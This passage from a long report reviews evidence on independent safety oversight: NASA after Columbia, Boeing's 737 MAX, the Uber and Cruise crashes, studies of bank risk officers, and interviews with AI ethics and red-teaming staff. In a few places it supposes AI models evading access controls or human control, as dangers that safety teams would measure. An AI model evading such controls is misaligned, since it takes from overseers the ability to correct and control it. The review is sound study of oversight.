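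Johnson lists Titan, the family that included the Air Force's heaviest rocket, among the rockets that the company checked. Yet *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) shows that Titan failed in 5 of 38 launches in the 1990s, or 13%. The 2.9% figure must therefore include many launches of more reliable rockets, or cover a different period. According to Spaceflight Now, three government failures involving Titan IV rockets cost nearly $3 billion in about 18 months.

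New rockets also fail more often than established ones, regardless of who checks them. In Chang's figures, four small rockets introduced around the 1990s (Pegasus, Taurus, Athena and Conestoga) failed in 7 of 39 launches, or 18%. The established Atlas and Delta families failed in 7 of 148, or about 5%. A company that used the new rockets for three-quarters of its launches and the older families for the rest would expect about 14.6% to fail, even if outside checking made no difference. New rockets probably made up less than three-quarters of actual commercial launches, so their higher failure rate may explain only part of the gap.

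After several Boeing launch failures, a review committee found that the checks used for the mature Delta II were inadequate for the new Delta III and Delta IV, and called for stronger independent checking (announced in Boeing, 1999). Unlike many accident inquiries, it concluded that pressure over cost and schedule had not contributed.

Outside experts can also distract from basic checks. Eleazer's *Launch failures* describes how retired Aerospace Corporation officials pressed for changes to an Atlas booster before a launch. The Air Force office was so busy with their concerns that nobody pushed for a simple inspection of a repaired engine, which would have revealed the fault.

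The company's checks also weakened, and Johnson says it reinvigorated them after a run of failures in the late 1990s. An official review blamed those failures partly on the government dismantling its oversight too early. Checking by a well-staffed outside body probably reduces failures, but the Board's two percentages don't show by how much.

### What NASA did with the recommendation

NASA started to reorganise before the Board had finished. The House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003) includes a plan for a NASA Engineering and Safety Center dated 15 August 2003, 11 days before the Board published its report. The centre's engineers could run independent tests, but the centre did not control the shuttle's requirements. In October, according to SpaceRef, the committee's chairman said that NASA's first ideas for reorganising fell "significantly short of the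 mark".

In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer delegated the power to senior specialists, called technical warrant holders, who ruled on standards and exceptions in their own fields. This was close to what the Board had asked for, but under Michael Griffin, who took over NASA that April, the agency soon moved the authority to engineering offices at the field centres. Rules issued in 2007 recognised separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Projects did not control these authorities' funding, and a reviewer who disagreed with a project manager could appeal as far as the head of NASA.

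The later version probably gave reviewers better access to the work, since they worked at the same centres as the engineers. It also exposed them to more production pressure, because a centre's director wants projects to keep bringing it work.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded objections to the next shuttle launch, because foam on another part of the tank might come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal. The shuttle flew safely in July, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. This time, the objections did reach the head of the agency before launch.

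After the Columbia accident, NASA flew 22 shuttle missions without losing another orbiter. If the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68%. The record is therefore weak evidence that the reorganisation made the shuttle safer.

### Boeing's delegated engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. Investigators asked why the Boeing engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf had not exposed the danger.

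The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misbehave. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several delegated engineers knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

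The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated engineers. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures are alarming, but it is hard to know whether Boeing was unusual without the same survey from other manufacturers. An international panel of regulators also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary viewed delegation more favourably in January 2020 and recommended keeping it, with improvements.

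In 2019 Boeing had its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units. It also created a product safety organisation and a safety committee of the board, and in 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. These changes moved engineers away from the managers responsible for deliveries, much as the Columbia investigators had recommended for NASA.

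In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that reorganising the delegated engineers' unit had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation, because managers could still influence engineers' pay and who would be sent home in a downturn. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently.

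A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's factory workers had removed the panel for a repair, and nobody had put back its four bolts. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. The accident offers little evidence about the 2019 reporting lines, because the mistake happened on the factory floor and design engineers would have had little chance to catch it.

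Another case tests those changes more directly. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, the reviewer was independent enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but the new structure did not stop the employee from trying to change that conclusion.

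### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it waited a second before responding to an emergency to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at her phone.

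Uber's self-driving division had no separate safety department, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The previous autumn it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that a manager had e-mailed executives five days before the crash, warning them about frequent collisions and poorly trained operators. Executives could have acted on the e-mail, but the division had no safety office that was required to investigate it.

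The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Kroll and colleagues put more emphasis on the system and call the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over. People are poor at supervising a machine that usually works, so a company that relies on them as a backup should expect some to stop paying attention.

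Uber suspended testing for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car, kept the original emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. It hired a head of safety from the federal road safety agency and began to build a safety management system like those in aviation. Uber agreed to sell the division in December 2020, so there was little time to see whether the new arrangement worked.

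In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's vehicle regulator the next day. At the meeting, Cruise's representatives played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which the regulator may not have seen because of a poor internet connection.

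The law firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise had commissioned the inquiry, so the conclusions about intent deserve some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other leaders. Cruise already had a vice president of safety, but it created the post of chief safety officer, which it said would report directly to the chief executive. It filled the post permanently in February 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. A more senior safety officer might have made sure that regulators heard about the dragging, but Cruise's staff already knew about it, and its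 leaders could have told the regulators themselves.

### Patterns across disasters

Kroll and colleagues find six patterns in disasters ranging from Chernobyl to the 737 MAX. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth or speed over safety, constantly rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and pass responsibility to operators and users. Kroll and colleagues see the same patterns in AI companies, for example where safety reviewers have no veto or where a company treats good benchmark scores as proof that a product is safe.

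The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows that a risk team can find a danger and still fail to prevent the harm. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds led depositors to withdraw their money.

Kroll and colleagues chose these disasters to illustrate the patterns, so their paper can't show how often the same habits end harmlessly. Suppose 80 of an industry's 100 companies have weak safety teams, and every company has a 5% chance of an accident. On average, four in five accidents would happen at companies with weak teams, even though the weak teams made no difference. NASA's history raises the same problem. The shuttle completed 87 missions between Challenger and Columbia while its safety staff depended on the programme for money.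 That arrangement may have made an accident more likely, but it can't explain by itself why one happened in 2003.

Kroll and colleagues argue that, to have any effect, an internal critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Appointing someone to disagree is not enough. In experiments, people who played devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew they were playing a part.

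They also argue that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will decide the outcome, so that staff don't have to win the same argument each time. Their example is the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep online services running. If a company decides that a service must work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

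An AI company could set a similar limit on how often a model evades access controls, and agree to stop training when the model exceeds it. Kroll and colleagues warn that error budgets work partly because reliable services are good for business in the long run. Where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests, they expect the commitment to hold only if someone outside the company enforces it.

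## Statistical studies of who the risk officer reports to

Accident investigators mostly study organisations that failed, so they can't say how often the same reporting line works well. Banking offers a better comparison. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who estimates how much the bank could lose and advises on limits to lending and trading. Some also have a risk committee of board members who oversee this work. Listed banks publish a good deal about both, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 put all these banks under strain at once.

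Researchers have studied whether a bank has a risk officer, how much standing the officer has, and whom the officer reports to. They have the least data on the reporting line.

### Thirteen banks with a known reporting line

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether American banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. They recorded how each bank was organised in 2006, then measured what its shareholders gained or lost from July 2007 to December 2008.

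The study covers 372 banks, but smaller banks rarely published enough detail about the risk officer. The result on reporting lines therefore comes from 85 mostly larger banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 served as the comparison group.

Shares in the 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their value. After adjusting for size, capital, type of business and other features, the study found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. If $100 of shares in a comparison bank fell to $74, $100 of shares in a similar bank would have fallen to about $98 if its risk officer reported to the board, and to about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. The pattern was the same when the researchers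 used profits instead of share returns, or adjusted for how each bank had done in the 1998 financial crisis.

These effects are too large to take at face value. With only seven banks in a group, one bank whose shares did 70 points better than expected would raise the group's average by 10 points. One version of the analysis fitted 22 variables to 55 banks, which leaves little information for estimating each variable's effect.

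The comparison group also mixes banks whose risk officer was on the executive board with banks that had a junior risk officer or none. The risk officer was an executive board member at 31 of the 85 banks, but only 11 of those officers are recorded as reporting to the board of directors or the chief executive. The other 20 banks are in the comparison group.

The banks had also chosen their own reporting lines. Cautious directors might ask to hear from the risk officer directly and keep the bank out of risky mortgages. Their caution would then explain both the reporting line and the better returns. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical way to rule this out.

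Having a risk officer on the executive board was not enough to improve share returns. The study estimated that a bank with a risk committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than about six times a year, and the average was about four.

### An index of the risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) over about 15 years. They built a Risk Management Index from six facts about each one:

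- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The six facts do not include who the risk officer reports to. The researchers weighted the facts using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combination that captures most of the differences between banks. This meant they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

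They compared the index with tail risk, which is the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days in a year, or 12 to 13 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across all banks and years.

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the index (a typical difference between banks) went with tail risk about 5% lower when the researchers compared different banks, and about 13% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. The average loss on a very bad day would therefore fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. The improvement is modest and more believable than the differences of 24 and 28 points in the study of reporting lines. Banks with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

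Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for anything permanent about the bank, such as a long tradition of caution, but not for a change in its attitude to risk. After a scare, a bank may promote its risk officer and cut back its riskiest business in the same year, and the promotion would then seem to have made the bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole result, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

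The study also gives mixed evidence for Woods's idea that safety teams gain influence after a failure. The index rose across the industry after the 1998 Russian financial crisis, as he would predict, although a 1999 law that let banks enter new businesses may also have contributed. But the banks with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did.

### When the law required a risk officer

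Studies of banks that chose their own arrangements share a weakness because the choice may reflect something else about the bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, took away some of that choice. The resulting rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used these rules as a natural experiment, an outside event that sorts organisations into groups much as a researcher would. They used two methods to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

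Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups change. Suppose the law makes some banks add a committee, and the typical daily swing in their share prices then falls from 3% to 2%. The committees may not have caused the fall, because the financial crisis was also ending. If the swing at banks that already had a committee fell from 3.2% to 2.1%, their risk fell by 1.1 points, compared with 1 point at the banks that added one. The new committees would then seem to have raised risk by 0.1 points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

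Regression discontinuity compares organisations just above and just below a threshold. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets needs a committee and one with $9.5 billion does not, though the two are probably much alike. If risk drops suddenly at $10 billion, the committee is the likely reason. But the researchers included banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets, so the largest could be more than five times the size of the smallest, which weakens the comparison.

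Neither method showed that a compulsory committee reduced risk. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, and slightly more at the banks that already had committees. For risk officers, difference-in-differences suggested an increase in share-price volatility equal to about 23% of the typical level.

That increase is probably not real. Only four banks in the analysis had to appoint a risk officer. The comparison banks' risk had risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which would make those four look worse. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer statistically significant. They could not check it with regression discontinuity because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

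The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also found no evidence that the committee or the officer affected risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the researchers, reports that they ran the analysis in 120 ways with data up to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest. The 120 versions reuse many of the same banks, so they provide much less evidence than 120 separate studies would.

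These results are evidence against large benefits from a legal requirement, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because only 14 banks in the 2019 analysis had to add a committee. The study also could not test reporting lines. The rules required risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether they did.

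### Banks that chose a committee

*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (LeBow College of Business, 2023) suggests that the banks that stood to gain from a risk committee may already have had one before the law required it. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking separately at banks that had set up a committee voluntarily and banks that added one because of the law. The first group had lower risk, especially if the committee's members were experts in risk, but the second group was no less risky after adding a committee.

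Their explanation is that a simple lender can judge most of its risks from ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks. A bank that trades complicated products needs other measures of risk and directors with the time and knowledge to question them.

The detailed results are mixed. Banks with voluntary committees lost less on their worst days, but their shares were more volatile overall. During the 2007–2008 crisis, large banks that already had a committee did no better than those without one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

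Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees in 2017. The chairs dealt directly with the risk officer, often by phone, and said that a good relationship brought them bad news earlier. They said regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which left less for finding out what the bank was doing. They and a few chairs at other financial firms also rated how often they disagreed with management on risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, and the average was 1.7. This could mean that the risk officer and the committee settled problems early, or that the committee rarely challenged anyone. The chairs had an obvious reason to present themselves as active.

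Every committee charter the researchers could obtain had the risk officer report to the committee in some form. If most large American banks now work this way, a new study of them could not easily compare banks with and without a reporting line to the board.

### Risk officers and derivatives

Appointing a risk officer could make a bank take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that from 1995 to 2010, banks that appointed risk officers went on to make more use of new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan.

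According to the American Sociological Association, risk officers stopped presenting themselves as people who reduced risk and began to promise higher profits. They came to see a bank's margin of safety as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a way to take as much risk as was permitted.

The other reason is moral licensing, which Pernell and colleagues apply to whole organisations. According to a University of Toronto article about the research, when a company created a senior post for risk, other managers thought somebody was already dealing with it, so they policed themselves less. For example, a trading manager who would once have hesitated over a large position might take it, assuming that the risk officer would object if it were dangerous. A researcher at an AI company might likewise skip a check because the safety team will test the model later.

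Licensing is plausible, but figures on derivatives can't show what trading managers were thinking. A bank can also use derivatives to protect itself, so holding more of them does not always mean more risk. Cause and effect may run the other way. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to have stronger risk management the following year, perhaps because the trading had created a need for it. The four banks that had to appoint a risk officer under the Dodd-Frank rules showed no significant increase in derivatives trading.

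### How far the results conflict

| What differed between banks | Banks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law made them add a risk committee | 14 that had to, 38 that already had one | No reduction in risk |
| Whether the law made them appoint a risk officer | 4 that had to, 19 that already had one | No reduction in risk, possibly an increase |
| The standing of the risk officer and committee | 72 | Lower tail risk where standing was higher |
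| Whom the risk officer reported to | 7 to the board, 6 to the chief executive, 72 others | Better returns with the board, worse with the chief executive |

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when the risk officer's presence, standing and reporting line are considered separately. The studies that look only at whether a bank has a risk officer find no reduction in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's index includes presence, but by 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer under their broad definition, so differences in banks' scores came from the officer's rank and pay and from the risk committee. This fits the theory of symbolic compliance, which predicts that an office's existence is a poor guide to its results and that its resources and influence are a better one.

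Two studies covering much the same years still partly conflict. One found that stronger risk management went with smaller losses on bad days, and the other found that appointing risk officers led banks into more derivatives. They could both be right if a respected risk officer kept the worst losses down while the bank did more trading. Another possible explanation is that some banks appointed risk officers but gave them little standing.

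The evidence that a risk officer's standing matters is fairly good, though the effect is modest. Reporting to the board may well help, but evidence from 13 banks in one crisis can't establish that. None of the studies tested whether changing who an otherwise weak risk officer reports to would help.

### Shareholders and the public

All of these studies measure risk or success mainly through a bank's share price, profits or loans, but what is good for shareholders can be bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of shareholders' money makes a bet with a 95% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 5% chance of losing $20 billion. The shareholders can't lose more than their $5 billion, so their average gain is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5, or $0.7 billion, and a risk officer who served only them would approve the bet. Lenders and taxpayers bear the rest of any loss, so the average result for everyone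 combined is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20, a loss of $0.05 billion.

Boards may want risks of this kind. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some tests. They suggest that boards had pushed banks towards risks that shareholders liked at the time. Reporting to the board can protect a risk officer from the chief executive, but not from shareholders who want more risk.

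This limits what AI companies can learn from banks. Having the head of safety or an internal audit team report directly to the board should help most with dangers that would also hurt the company, such as a failed product or a lawsuit. It would help less where the harm falls on outsiders who can't make the company pay.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Pollution is a more direct measure of harm to outsiders. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies began the Responsible Care programme. The American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the programme's early years, no outside body checked compliance, and the association did not punish members that fell short. The programme's record shows whether companies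 behave better after they adopt their own safety system, although it did not set reporting lines.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

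*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the programme and those that did not. It estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

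The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership made an accident at a plant about 69% less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, the programme worked where safety was also in the company's interest. These studies cover the years before the association required outside auditors to certify members' management systems, so they don't show whether outside checks would have reduced pollution too.

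## Interviews and surveys inside technology companies

A bank's published accounts may show that it has a risk officer, but not what happened when the officer last objected to a deal. To learn how technology companies handle objections, researchers have interviewed the people who raise them. Most worked in "responsible AI" or AI ethics, which covers problems such as bias, privacy and decisions nobody can explain. Four studies published between 2019 and 2024 describe the early years of this work. Both the companies and the technology have changed a great deal since then, so the studies are now a historical record.

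### Where companies put their first ethics staff

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) based *Owning Ethics* on their own observation of the industry and interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with offices in California and more than 1,000 employees. Most of the 17 were "ethics owners", staff responsible for ethics across a company. These ethics owners struggled to say where their job belonged, because the legal, policy, research, product design and content moderation departments all did similar work. They also disagreed about whether to report to an inward-looking executive, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. Several said that technology companies grow so fast that they become very large before they organise themselves properly. This fits Stinchcombe's argument that people in new organisations have to invent their own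 roles.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, excluding anyone who did only research. Fourteen interviewees worked alone, and 11 did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models being prepared for release.

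A few of these organisations had embedded responsible AI staff in product groups, and others had staff who worked across groups. Rakova and colleagues list both arrangements as helpful but do not compare them. Embedded staff said one difficulty was that they often had to express their results in the product team's measures, such as clicks or new users. If removing a bias from a recommendation system lowers clicks, the reviewer appears to have made the product worse.

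Central teams were easier to overlook. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they knew of a responsible AI or ethics team where they worked. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team. The managers came from the researchers' personal networks, so the figure is little more than anecdotal. A director at another large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not audit every product.

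### Advice that came too late

For the main part of their study, Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. Most interviewees said that product teams were friendly and willing to help. But the teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it, when a serious objection could mean missing the launch date. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the idea stage. Several described cases where the right choice was to leave AI out of a feature, which is much easier to accept before anyone has built the feature.

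Product managers controlled the time and money, and companies judged their staff mainly on launches, revenue and numbers of users. If an ethics reviewer found that a dataset was biased, the reviewer often had to persuade the product team to pay for a new one from its own budget. Woods described the same problem at NASA.

Reorganisations made the problem worse. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Because ethics staff had little formal authority, they relied on knowing the right engineer or manager, and each reorganisation broke some of those relationships.

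### Who could stop the work

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for such vetoes is not surprising.

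By 2023 some organisations had given committees the power to decide whether an algorithm went ahead, but mostly outside the technology sector. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 technical staff in the summer of 2023 in finance, health, technology, government and other fields. Eight worked with an algorithm review board, a committee that examines algorithms before or during their use. Five of the eight boards had this power, three in health and two in finance. The only technology board did not, and its members were volunteers who reviewed documents as a release approached.

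Finance and health already had strict rules and risk departments that a new board could join. Ten of the 17 interviewees said fitting in with existing bodies was important to success, and six mentioned support from leaders. A technology company without such bodies would have to build more from scratch.

Reviews by boards with veto power were not always slow. At one financial company, low-risk algorithms could get approval almost instantly and complex ones in two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, the full review could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Some boards took part from the planning stage, so they could ask for changes before the final decision.

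Nearly everyone struggled to say how they would know whether a board was working. Some counted reviews and approvals, but nobody said what number would mean success. One financial company used a lack of public failures as its measure, which would make a board that never caught anything look successful until the first public failure.

### The personal cost of objecting

Staff who can't stop a launch have to persuade someone who can, and this puts their careers at risk. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He had realised that if a problem surfaced close to launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were also often the most committed to the work.

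Some interviewees avoided the risk by never mentioning ethics. One told product teams she was there to help them make a better product, and found that everyone could support this. The tactic probably works less well when a product harms people other than its customers.

Metcalf and colleagues also saw a danger in the industry's habit of breaking rules and moving on, which they compared with the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. They thought technology companies were worse off in one way, because NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, such as the death of a crew, and the companies had not.

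### What experts wanted in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 experts who replied, 25 worked at the labs. Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

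| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models | 1.8 |
| Assess risks before training | 1.6 |
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Set up a risk committee of the board | 1.4 |
| Set up an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |

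The experts supported review at every stage, but most strongly just before release. Ethics staff had complained that joining at that stage was too late. The experts' support was weakest for treating internal use like a public release. Anthropic has since added a review before internal use, for Claude Mythos Preview. In 2023, the researchers found no public evidence that any of the labs had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team.

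On average, the experts agreed with all 50 practices, but agreeing on a questionnaire commits them to nothing. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording also raised agreement. An expert may favour pausing development in principle and still object to a particular pause that delays work by a month. Lab staff rated pausing lower than the other experts did, at 1.4 against 1.9, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

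### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent research suggests that responsible AI work has become better organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, developers typically tested for bias because of a scandal or personal conviction. From 2023, researchers more often found specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and, for some staff, performance targets that included documenting a model's flaws. Some teams had also begun to consider bias while still deciding what to build.

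One of the 161 studies interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, which avoids comparing different groups in different years, a method that can mislead. They too thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Progress was uneven, however. Some organisations in finance, health and recruitment formally required fairness testing without assigning it to anyone who knew how to do it, which looks like symbolic compliance. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, so they know the industry well but are not outsiders.

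Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found that review still came late in newer work on generative AI. They interviewed 17 people in China, including five university researchers, about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to learn how it can cause harm. Testing often took place after developers had finished the product, just before its release. One tester at an outside firm recalled that furious managers had ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defenders to win.

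In several of these organisations, the same people looked for flaws and worked on the fixes. This partly solves the empty gun problem, but testers may judge their own fixes too generously.

The most direct recent evidence from frontier companies comes from outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that pilot assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest independent review of how companies use their own models is feasible and valuable. "Embedded" here refers to outsiders who work inside the company, not staff who answer to a product manager. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to having such evaluators. The pilots were limited in scope and did not cover every safety-critical use. They also examined the companies' use of AI, so they can't replace interviews with safety staff about what happens when those staff object.

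### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, so at most about one in six took part. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who accepted may have had unusual experiences. If managers had overruled a third of all ethics staff, and those staff were three times as likely as the others to agree to an interview, they would make up 60% of the sample. People with the worst experiences could instead be underrepresented if they had signed the strictest agreements.

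Confidentiality also stops researchers from checking what they hear. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews with people who test language models, explains that companies usually do this testing where researchers can't observe it. Several of its participants were students or academics, who may know little about the pressures inside a company.

Few interviewees had the final say over a launch. Hadley and colleagues chose technical staff over leaders because they wanted people with practical experience. This is a sensible way to learn about daily work, but it leaves out the manager's side. A manager who ignored a warning may have been trying to meet a deadline, or may have known that another team had already fixed the problem.

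None of these interview studies measured whether one arrangement led to less harm than another. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. The interviews are therefore much more useful for identifying obstacles than for ranking solutions. Late review is the best supported of these obstacles, because Ali and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found it in different countries and different kinds of work.

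An AI company could get better figures by copying the anonymous survey that American aircraft makers must give their delegated engineers each year. The company would ask every safety reviewer when they first saw each model, whether anyone had pressed them to approve it, and whether an objection had changed the decision. Asking everyone would reduce the bias that comes from hearing only from volunteers, and repeating the survey after a reorganisation would show whether the answers had changed.

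### From ethics teams to catastrophic-risk teams

Today's catastrophic-risk teams look for dangers such as a model that could help someone build a weapon or that could evade human control. Some of the problems that early ethics teams faced should be less serious for them. They have only a few new models a year to review, whereas an ethics team might have had to cover hundreds of products. They also have a place in a written procedure. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, has a group of senior staff recommend safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The findings about volunteers, unknown teams and confusion over who is responsible are therefore the least likely to carry over.

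Catastrophic-risk teams may also find it easier to define failure. Engineers used to ask one ethics worker whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was good enough, and there was often no clear answer. Companies can name a dangerous capability in advance in a safety framework, although they still lack agreed tests for it.

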